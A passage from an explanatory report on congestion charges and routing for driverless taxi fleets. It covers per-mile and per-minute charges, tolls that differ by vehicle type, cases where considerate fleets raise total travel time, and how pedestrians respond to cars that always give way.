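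On the two roads, the result again depends on how outsiders respond. Suppose they pay the standard charges and always take the cheaper road, while the fleet pays only 9 and 4.5. A trip now costs the fleet the equivalent of 24 minutes on A and 24.5 on B, so it sends all its cars to A. Outsiders move to B until each road has 500 cars again. The discount saves the operator a minute's worth of money per car but does not improve traffic.

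The evidence from airports conflicts. Some studies found shorter delays where one airline dominates, which suggests that such airlines schedule their flights to avoid delaying their own planes. But Daniel found that flights at Minneapolis–St Paul were too bunched together for Northwest, the dominant airline there, to have been doing this.

Morrison and Winston (2007), in *Another Look at Airport Congestion Pricing*, estimated how much it would matter if the charges were wrong. They modelled 74 American airports with data from 2005, assuming that airlines do take their own delays into account. About a third of all delay fell on the airline that caused it. Replacing the existing weight-based landing fees with the right charges would have produced benefits of $2.7 billion a year, compared with $2.5 billion for the standard charges, which also bill airlines for the delay they impose on themselves.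 The standard charges achieved about four-fifths of the possible gain at Minneapolis–St Paul, where airlines bore 44 per cent of the delay they caused, and nearly all of it at Los Angeles, where they bore 15 per cent.

Morrison and Winston preferred the standard charges partly for political reasons. Under the alternative, small airlines would pay more than large ones to land at the same hour and would see this as "blatantly inequitable". Brueckner and Van Dender also lean towards the standard, full charges, which are correct if Daniel is right and a tolerable mistake otherwise. No airport had tried either version when Brueckner wrote lecture notes on the subject at UC Irvine, although American airports were already allowed to vary landing fees by time of day.

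The discount is therefore too small to matter for a taxi company with a few per cent of a city's traffic. It could matter where the company has most of the cars, such as in an airport pick-up zone. A company that dominant may also run too few cars to keep fares high, as Brueckner and Van Dender note of airlines. A congestion charge would then discourage trips that high fares already discourage too much, so the city would need a separate remedy for the fares.

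### Vehicles that take up different amounts of road

We have assumed so far that every car on a road adds the same delay, but automated cars that follow one another closely may add less than human-driven cars. Lazar, Coogan and Pedarsani (2019) showed in *Optimal Tolling for Heterogeneous Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* that when cars differ in this way, charging every car the same toll can leave traffic very far from the optimum.

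Their example has two roads and equal numbers of human-driven and automated cars. Scaled up to 1,000 of each, and with one type causing three times as much delay as the other, the travel times in minutes are

road 1: 30h + 10a

road 2: 10h + 30a

where h and a are the thousands of human-driven and automated cars on that road. If the automated cars take road 1 and the human drivers take road 2, every trip lasts 10 minutes. If they are the other way round, every trip lasts 30 minutes, yet nobody can save time by switching, because the other road also takes 30. Both arrangements are equilibria.

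A uniform toll barely improves the bad outcome. The best one charges cars on road 1 the equivalent of 10 minutes of travel time, and it can still leave 750 human drivers on road 1 and everyone else on road 2, with an average trip of 28.75 minutes. A higher toll would push more human drivers off road 1, but it would also further discourage the automated cars that should be using it.

If one type causes k times as much delay as the other, the total delay in the researchers' units is

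| Situation | Total delay | k = 3 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimum | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Worst equilibrium, best uniform toll | (7k + 3)/4 − 1/(k + 1) | 5.75 | 18.2 |
| Worst equilibrium, no toll | 2k | 6 | 20 |

The gap between the first two rows grows without limit as k rises, but tolls that differ by type of car close it. At the optimum, one more human-driven car would add 30 minutes of total delay on road 1 and 10 on road 2, while one more automated car would add 10 on road 1 and 30 on road 2. If the tolls equal these delays, a human driver in the bad arrangement faces a combined travel time and toll equivalent to 60 minutes on road 1 and 40 on road 2, and so switches to road 2.

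*Optimal Tolling for Multitype Mixed Autonomous Traffic Networks* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2020) extended the result to any number of vehicle types on parallel roads. *The Role of Differentiation in Tolling of Traffic Networks with Mixed Autonomy* (Lazar and Pedarsani, 2021) proved that tolls of this kind reach the optimum on any network if delays rise linearly with traffic. The proofs assume a fixed number of trips, drivers who all value their time equally, and an authority that has already calculated the optimum. They also assume that each automated car chooses its own route, so they don't cover an operator that controls a thousand cars.

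The phrase "arbitrarily far" describes only the worst equilibrium. In this example, the optimum is also an equilibrium, even without tolls. The example requires a road where automated cars cause more delay than human drivers, perhaps because the automated cars are very cautious around pedestrians.

On parallel roads, the tolls for human-driven and automated cars need to differ only by a tiny amount. For example, a human driver might pay one cent extra on road 1 and an automated car one cent extra on road 2. Such a small difference would reassure people who object to separate prices, but it only works if drivers change roads to save a cent. The drivers described earlier, who tolerate a road two minutes slower, would not change roads for so little.

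A city might prefer tolls that adjust automatically to current traffic because it can set them without calculating the best arrangement of vehicles across roads. Lazar and Pedarsani show that these tolls can fail when vehicle types differ. If one type causes nine times as much delay as the other, total delay can settle at 1.8 times the minimum or more. The tolls encourage a driver to switch roads whenever that switch alone would reduce total delay, but reaching the best arrangement may require many drivers to switch at once.

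Tolls that reduce delay can still look unfair. In another example from Lazar and colleagues, with a highway, an urban road and a residential street, tolls set by vehicle type cut total delay from 25.6 to 12.9. Human drivers had to leave the highway, and most moved to the residential street. Everyone was better off than in the worst equilibrium, even after paying the toll, but the automated cars got the fastest road. Lazar and Pedarsani acknowledge that human drivers would probably pay more than the users of automated cars, who may be richer, and that charging by vehicle type raises privacy concerns.

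### What driverless taxis pay in 2026

Actual charges are much cruder. San Francisco has taxed ride-hailing fares since January 2020, and the tax also covers driverless taxis. According to the city Treasurer's *Traffic Congestion Mitigation Tax (TCM)*, the rate is 3.25 per cent, or 1.5 per cent if the passenger asks to share the ride. Trips in electric cars were taxed at 1.5 per cent until the end of 2024, so the rate for an unshared Waymo trip has since more than doubled.

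The tax on a $20 fare is 65 cents whether the car drives through rush hour or along an empty street at three in the morning, so it gives the operator no reason to choose a less crowded road. The company pays no tax for driving an empty car around, because an empty car earns no fare.

Nobody appears to have measured the tax's effect on driverless fleets. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Congestion Management Program 2025* (2025) found that speeds on main roads and freeways fell by 4 to 6 per cent between 2024 and 2025, but they might have fallen further without the tax. New York City began charging drivers to enter the busiest part of Manhattan in January 2025. There is no evidence from there either, because political opposition was still keeping Waymo's taxis out of the city in June 2026, as Popa (2026) reports in *New York City has defeated Waymo*.

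Washington, D.C., came closer to charging for empty miles. The D.C. Council's *Autonomous Vehicle Deployment Authorization Amendment Act of 2026* (2026), a bill that three councilmembers introduced in May, would have allowed driverless taxis and charged their operators 15 cents for every mile, with or without a passenger. Its sponsor, Charles Allen, wanted to discourage companies from sending empty cars around, according to Axios' *New bill would allow robotaxis on D.C. streets* (2026). A council committee voted the bill down on 12 November, as Bash (2026) reports in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*.

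The charge would have cost Waymo 42 cents per trip in California, where its cars drive about 2.8 empty miles for each trip. At Millard-Ball's estimate of running costs, the charge would have made each empty mile about 70 per cent more expensive.

But a charge per mile does little to discourage crawling. The table adds the 15 cents to Millard-Ball's estimates of what it costs a private driverless car to wait in downtown San Francisco.

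| Way of waiting | Cost per hour without the charge | Cost per hour with it |
|---|---|---|
| Paid parking | $2.94 | $2.94 |
| Circling at 14 km/h | $1.98 | $3.28 |
| Circling at 2 km/h | $0.48 | $0.67 |

Parking becomes cheaper than circling at an ordinary speed, as Allen intended, but crawling is still cheaper than either. Its advantage over ordinary circling grows from $1.50 to $2.61 an hour. A charge for each minute on a busy street would avoid this problem, because a slow car would pay more for the same distance.

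The D.C. bill also included a $1 million application fee and $5 million for the first three-year permit, and it limited each company to 200 cars until 2028. Spread over 200 cars for three years, the fees come to $10,000 per car per year. At the roughly 46,700 miles a year that Waymo's Californian cars average, that is about 21 cents a mile, more than the mileage charge. Because an extra empty mile adds nothing to these fees, they would have influenced whether a company came to Washington but not how its cars behaved there. A ride-hailing company with human drivers pays application fees of only $5,500, according to Sidley's *D.C. Council Proposes a Costly Path for Autonomous Vehicles*.

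Others favour a mileage fee to replace lost fuel tax. In the Eno Center for Transportation's *Robotaxis are Skipping the Pump and the Meter*, Abdelhalim argues that electric taxis wear out the roads without paying this tax. Petrol-driven SUVs covering the 66.7 million miles that Waymo's Californian service drove in 2025 would have generated about $2.7 million in fuel tax, or 4 cents a mile, roughly a quarter of the D.C. rate. A fee that replaces fuel tax can be the same everywhere, but a fee for delay should be high on a crowded street and close to zero on an empty one.

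### How wrong can the charge be?

To set the charge, a city has to know how many outsiders use each road, how much one more car slows them and what their time is worth. Moderate errors add little travel time. If the city sets both charges for the fleet of 100 a fifth too high or too low, total travel time is about 7 minutes above the optimum, compared with 75 minutes with no charge.

A fixed charge also works better than the previous section's fixed cap when traffic changes. Suppose the city keeps the charges worth 9 and 4.5 minutes when the number of outsiders changes from 900.

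| Outsiders | Best number of fleet cars on A | With the fixed charges | With the fixed cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 67 | 58 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 33 | 42 | 0 |

The charges waste about 2 minutes of total travel time on either day, and the cap wastes about 33.

Charges that are far too low don't change the fleet's routes. The fleet keeps every car on A until the charge there exceeds the charge on B by 45 cents, the value of 1.5 minutes. The right difference is $1.35. A city that charged 40 cents more on A than on B would collect money every morning without moving any cars off A.

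Driverless cars should make accurate charges easier to collect, because the operator already knows where each car is. *Congestion Pricing in a World of Self-driving vehicles* (2018) suggests that this technology could bring practical schemes close to the theoretical ideal. The city would still need the data, which operators in California have been reluctant to publish.

### Who ends up paying?

With the right charges, the fleet of 100 pays $202.50 every morning. The operator may well pass this on by adding about $2 to each fare, but it has the same reason to use B, because sending a car down A still costs it $1.35 more than sending it down B. If the higher fare puts some people off travelling, that is appropriate, because their trips delay others.

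People delayed by the fleet don't automatically receive any of the money. San Francisco spends its tax on public transport and street safety, and the D.C. bill would have split the revenue between public transport and help for taxi and ride-hailing drivers. A motorist on road A might benefit from a better bus service, but probably by less than they lost.

The city could pay the $202.50 directly to the 900 outsiders. An equal split would give each of them 22.5 cents, exactly the value of their average delay compared with a morning when the fleet stays off the roads. But drivers on A lose a full minute, worth 30 cents, while those on B lose half a minute, worth 15. Paying each driver for their own delay would be fairer, but it would weaken their reason to avoid a crowded road. The charge covers only delay, so none of these payments would help Chuck Hudson sleep.

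Operators also have a complaint about fairness, because if the fleet's 100 passengers drove themselves and split evenly between the roads, they would delay the other 900 drivers by just as much and pay nothing. A charge on driverless taxis alone could therefore send passengers back to their own cars without reducing congestion. Charging every driver would solve this, but voters are much less likely to accept it.

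A compromise is to charge the fleet 67.5 cents for each car on A and pay it 67.5 cents for each car on B. The difference between A and B is still $1.35, so the fleet still sends 50 cars each way, and the payments cancel out. Passengers have no new reason to give up the taxi. But the operator no longer pays for the delay its cars cause just by being on the road, even when empty.

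## Can a fleet that cares about outsiders make things worse?

A charge equal to the value of the extra delay a car causes others makes a self-interested car choose the same route as a considerate one. If every car chooses this way, and each is a tiny part of the traffic, total travel time falls to its minimum. If only some cars do, total travel time can end up higher than if all of them had been selfish.

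When a considerate car leaves a busy road to spare the people on it, the road gets slightly faster, and self-interested drivers move in until it is as slow as before. On roads A and B this does no harm, because a driver who moves to A frees a place on B, which the considerate car has just joined. Total travel time rises only if the considerate car ends up on a slower road than the one the other driver left.

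### Three roads, one of them closed to the fleet

Suppose 500 driverless cars and 500 human drivers make the same trip.

| Road | Travel time with x cars (minutes) | Open to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39 | Everybody |
| 2 | x/25 | Everybody |
| 3 | 20 | Human drivers only |

If everybody is selfish, the driverless cars take road 2, the human drivers take road 3, and every trip lasts 20 minutes.

Suppose each driverless car gives other people's time the same weight as its own passenger's. A car that moves from road 2 to road 1 makes its own trip 19 minutes longer and saves the other 499 cars a total of about 20 minutes, so it moves. Road 2 is then slightly faster than road 3, so a human driver switches to it and the saving disappears. The remaining driverless cars face the same choice in turn, until all 500 are on road 1.

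| | Everybody selfish | Driverless cars considerate |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars' trip (minutes) | 20 | 39 |
| Human drivers' trip (minutes) | 20 | 20 |
| Mean trip (minutes) | 20 | 29.5 |

Five hundred passengers lose 19 minutes each, and nobody gains. At the system optimum, only 13 cars would have taken road 1, saving about six minutes in total.

The example adapts one from *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Brown, 2020). In Brown's version, road 1 would take 40 minutes, so the mean trip would be 30 minutes, 1.5 times the mean under selfish routing. But the driverless cars would then have no reason to prefer road 1 to road 2, and the bad outcome would be only one of several equilibria.

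This example works only if different roads are open to the two groups, which can happen in practice. The permit restriction described earlier, which the California DMV imposed on Waymo on 11 November 2026, closed the state's freeways to the company's driverless cars but not to human drivers. Brown also points out that tolls can do the same damage if some drivers ignore them. A city that charged only driverless cars for the delay they cause could push them onto road 1 in the same way.

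### How large the harm can be

Brown's model has one origin, one destination and two groups of drivers: selfish ones, and considerate ones who count the marginal cost to others in full. Brown divides the total travel time of this mixed population by the total if everyone were selfish, and calls the highest possible value the perversity index. For networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side, it is

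1 + p × the smaller group's share of traffic

where p is the highest power of the number of cars in the travel-time functions. Roads A and B have p = 1, and traffic engineers commonly use p = 4.

| Share of considerate cars | Highest ratio, p = 1 | Highest ratio, p = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.05 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 2 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 3 |
| 75% | 1.25 | 2 |

The maximum is 1 + p/2, when the two groups are equal in size. With only selfish drivers, the total can never exceed 4/3 of the optimum if p = 1, or about 2.15 times the optimum if p = 4. A half-considerate population can therefore do worse than an entirely selfish one ever could, which is the reason for Brown's title. For p = 1, this can happen when considerate cars make up between a third and two-thirds of traffic.

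The proof also shows that, on these networks, selfish drivers as a group never spend more time travelling than they would if everybody were selfish. When p = 1, the average trip time of considerate cars can at most double. If they make up a quarter of traffic, total travel time can therefore rise by at most a quarter, and the whole loss falls on their own passengers. A city that cared only about outsiders would have no reason to object to such a fleet, at least while its passengers kept using it.

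These worst cases occur only on badly designed networks. With a fleet share of 5 per cent and p = 1, even the worst network raises the total by only 5 per cent.

### When consideration is safe

Earlier work that Brown cites found that considerate drivers never raise total travel time on parallel roads open to everyone. *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Hill and Brown, 2024) extends this guarantee to other networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. In these networks, increasing the share of considerate drivers never raises total travel time, provided that all drivers can use every route and can continue from any stretch of road onto any stretch that begins where it ends.

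A ban on one turn is enough to violate the last condition. Suppose a trip has two stages, and in each stage drivers choose between a street that takes x/50 minutes, where x is the number of drivers on it, and a main road that always takes 10. The ban stops drivers from using the main road in both stages. There is also a bypass that always takes 30 minutes. If all 1,000 drivers are selfish, each uses one street and one main road, and every trip takes 20 minutes.

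If half of the drivers become considerate, they can end up taking the bypass to relieve the streets. The selfish drivers respond by taking the street in both stages, which still takes them 20 minutes. The mean trip rises to 25 minutes, the same proportional increase as in Hill and Brown's original example. Without the ban, considerate drivers could take the main road twice, which would also take 20 minutes and delay nobody.

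Such guarantees cover whole classes of networks, but a city has just one. Yi and Wei worked out conditions that an analyst can check for a particular network:

- Considerate cars have no effect if every route takes the same time when empty, because they then rank the routes exactly as selfish drivers do.
- They never raise the total if no route ends up with more human drivers than it had before. This is always possible on groups of parallel roads joined end to end.
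- A small number of them raises the total if they move to a route that no human driver uses and lose more time there than human drivers save after adjusting their own routes. This test also requires travel times that rise in a straight line with traffic, and some technical conditions.

In one of Yi and Wei's numerical examples, total travel time rises until considerate cars make up about 5 per cent of traffic. If the units are minutes, every trip takes 13.9 minutes before the considerate cars arrive. A considerate car that switches to an unused direct road takes 4.41 minutes longer. If nobody reacted, the switch would save other drivers at least 4.89 minutes in total, so it looks worthwhile. But human drivers change their routes in response, which reduces the saving to 4.38 minutes, slightly less than the time the considerate car loses.

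At most, considerate cars raised the total by only about 0.1 per cent compared with having none. At that peak, human drivers' trips were about 1.4 per cent shorter, while the considerate cars' trips were about a third longer. When the direct road had a different travel time, considerate cars reduced the total.

This mechanism does not explain why larger weights slowed traffic in Psarou and colleagues' simulations, where human drivers had stopped adapting. At motorway on-ramps, too, considerate cars reduce total delay only under certain conditions. In *Employing Altruistic Vehicles at On-ramps to Improve the Social Traffic Conditions*, Li, Brown and Horowitz (2021) derived what share of cars must be considerate, and how considerate they must be, for total delay to fall.

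Even fully considerate drivers can settle into a bad equilibrium if each one is a noticeable part of the traffic. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (Chen, de Keijzer and colleagues, 2011) studies drivers who each give a weight of α to everybody's total delay and 1 − α to their own. When delays rise linearly with traffic, the total delay in the worst equilibrium can be (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) times the minimum possible. This ratio rises from 2.5 when everybody is selfish (α = 0) to 3 when everybody is fully considerate (α = 1).

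This happens because several drivers may have to switch together to improve matters, and a considerate driver won't switch alone if that would hurt others. The best equilibrium still improves as drivers become more considerate, and so does the worst one if each driver picks one road from a set open to all. In that case, the limit falls from 4/3 when all drivers are selfish to 1 when all are fully considerate.

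### Anticipating how drivers respond

A central controller does not avoid these mistakes if travel times rise with traffic at a steady or increasing rate and the controller takes human drivers' routes as given. Yi and Wei proved that, under these conditions, it reaches the same equilibria as cars that each act separately to minimise everybody's travel time.

A planner can do better by moving first and predicting the response, like the car in the leader-follower games described earlier. On the three roads, it would predict that human drivers will fill any space on road 2, so it would leave the driverless cars there. A planner that predicts correctly never has to do worse than selfish routing, because it can send its cars where they would have gone anyway.

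How much better a fleet that cares about outsiders can do depends on its size. Suppose outsiders always switch to the faster of roads A and B, while a planner routes the fleet to minimise everybody's travel time.

| Fleet size | Fleet's trip (minutes) | Outsiders' trip (minutes) | Mean trip (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 333 or fewer | 18.33 | 18.33 | 18.33 |
| 400 | 19 | 17 | 17.8 |
| 500 | 20 | 15 | 17.5 |

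*Stackelberg thresholds in network routing games or the value of altruism* (Sharma and Williamson, 2009) gives a formula for the smallest fleet that can make a difference on parallel roads where delays rise linearly with traffic. The threshold is the lowest number of cars on any road that carries fewer cars at the selfish equilibrium than it should. In this example, that is road B, with 333 cars. A self-interested fleet needs more than 500 cars before it changes anything, so caring about outsiders lowers the threshold, but it is still larger than today's taxi fleets.

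*Stackelberg Routing in Arbitrary Networks* (Bonifaci, Harks and Schäfer, 2010) reports that finding the best assignment is NP-hard even for parallel roads where delays rise in a straight line with traffic. Researchers therefore study simpler rules. Both rules in the next table start by calculating the plan that minimises total travel time for all traffic. "Slowest first" then fills the slowest roads in that plan with fleet cars. "Proportional" spreads the fleet over the roads in the same proportions as the plan. The table shows the highest possible ratio of total travel time to the minimum for straight-line delays.

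| Fleet share | Slowest first, parallel roads | Proportional, any network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 10% | 1.29 | 1.31 |
| 25% | 1.23 | 1.27 |
| 50% | 1.14 | 1.21 |
| 90% | 1.03 | 1.06 |

The choice of rule can matter more than these limits suggest. With 500 fleet cars on the two roads, "slowest first" puts them all on B and reaches the optimum. "Proportional" puts 250 on each road, but the outsiders then fill the remaining places until both roads take 18.33 minutes again, which is no improvement. Still, Bonifaci and colleagues proved that when delays rise in a straight line with traffic, the total travel time under "proportional" is never more than 12 per cent above the total under the best possible strategy.

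If delays can rise more steeply, the guarantees weaken. On parallel roads, "slowest first" keeps the total delay to at most 1/α times the optimum, where α is the fleet's share of traffic, so the guarantee for a fleet with a 10 per cent share is only a factor of ten. On general networks, no strategy guarantees any fixed factor. Bonifaci and colleagues constructed networks on which the ratio of total delay to the optimum grows with the size of the network, however the planner routes its cars, unless it controls all the traffic.

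Kolarich and Mehr (2022), in *Stackelberg Routing of Autonomous Cars in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic Networks*, adapted the proportional rule to automated cars that take up less road by driving close together. Selfish routing can be worse in this mixed traffic. If an automated car adds half as much delay as a human-driven one, the known limit on total delay under selfish routing is twice the optimum instead of 4/3 of it. Kolarich and Mehr derived a limit for their rule on any network where delay rises in a straight line with traffic.

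These results all concern traffic that has settled down, but real traffic has accidents and drivers who take time to react. Lazar, Bıyık and colleagues (2019), in *Learning How to Dynamically Route Autonomous Vehicles on Shared Roads*, simulated human drivers who gradually move towards routes that currently look faster. Even a small two-route network had about 10⁸² possible states at a coarse level of detail, too many to work through one by one, so they trained a neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the driverless cars' routes. On parallel roads, it brought traffic from heavy congestion, or from the aftermath of an accident, to the best equilibrium that selfish human drivers allow.

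Lazar and colleagues assume that a city can persuade the fleet's owner to cooperate, perhaps by paying for it. Persuading the owner may be the hardest part, because in the two-road example a fleet of 500 reaches the optimum only if its passengers accept trips five minutes longer than everyone else's.

### Cars that always give way

People can respond to a considerate car by changing how they behave towards it, as well as by changing roads. Adam Millard-Ball made this argument about pedestrians in a 2016 study, *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*. According to UC Santa Cruz, his model suggests that people can step out in front of driverless cars with impunity because the cars are designed to avoid risk.

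Some of this would be welcome, since pedestrians save time too when they don't have to wait. But suppose one person reaches a crossing every six seconds and takes six seconds to cross. A car that yields to each of them never moves, and neither does the traffic behind it. If people instead waited and crossed together every 30 seconds, cars could use the road for 24 of those seconds.

Laboratory experiments support the idea that people take advantage of machines. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* cites a finding that people cheat about three times as often when dealing with a machine as when dealing with another person. *The art of compensation* cites a survey of more than 90 experiments with computerised players, which found that people behave more selfishly towards them and try to exploit them.

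The same paper describes an experiment in which six players together had to contribute enough money to avoid a shared loss. Replacing three of the people with programs that had succeeded at this task before did not make the groups more successful, but the remaining people earned more on average, which suggests that they left more of the contributing to the programs.

Unconditional kindness may even invite this. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and knew whether the partner was a person or a language model. They cooperated with models designed to act fairly about as often as with other people. They cooperated significantly less with both selfish models and models that nearly always cooperated. Because the partner changed every round, people were responding to a type of partner, much as a pedestrian might respond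 to any car with a taxi company's logo.

These games involved small sums of money, whereas a mistake in traffic can injure somebody. *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019) provides the closest evidence from driving. In its online experiment, some people took the right of way from a driverless car in a simplified scenario, and a car that adapted its driving to punish this behaviour significantly reduced repeat offences. But people don't exploit every opportunity. In the virtual junction experiment described earlier, the car that always yielded still crossed first in 24 per cent of trials.

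Soni and Fox (2026) tested a different response with a real driverless car in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*. They treat each encounter as a game of chicken, in which each side wants the other to yield but both lose if neither does. A car that always yields loses every time, so they propose that it yield almost always instead. A pedestrian who pushes in then runs a very small risk of a collision, or a larger risk that the car comes uncomfortably close.

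Even a tiny risk of collision could persuade a pedestrian to wait. If waiting would take five seconds, and the pedestrian considers a collision as bad as losing ten million seconds, a one-in-two-million chance of being hit is enough to make waiting worthwhile. But the threat has to be real, so a large fleet that repeated it millions of times could eventually injure somebody over a few seconds' delay.

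Coming uncomfortably close is a milder threat, but it may be enough. The game fitted pedestrians' behaviour well in Soni and Fox's experiment, and the results suggest that people were protecting their personal space as well as avoiding collisions. However, the researchers had to constrain the experiment to keep participants safe, so people may respond differently to a car on an ordinary street.
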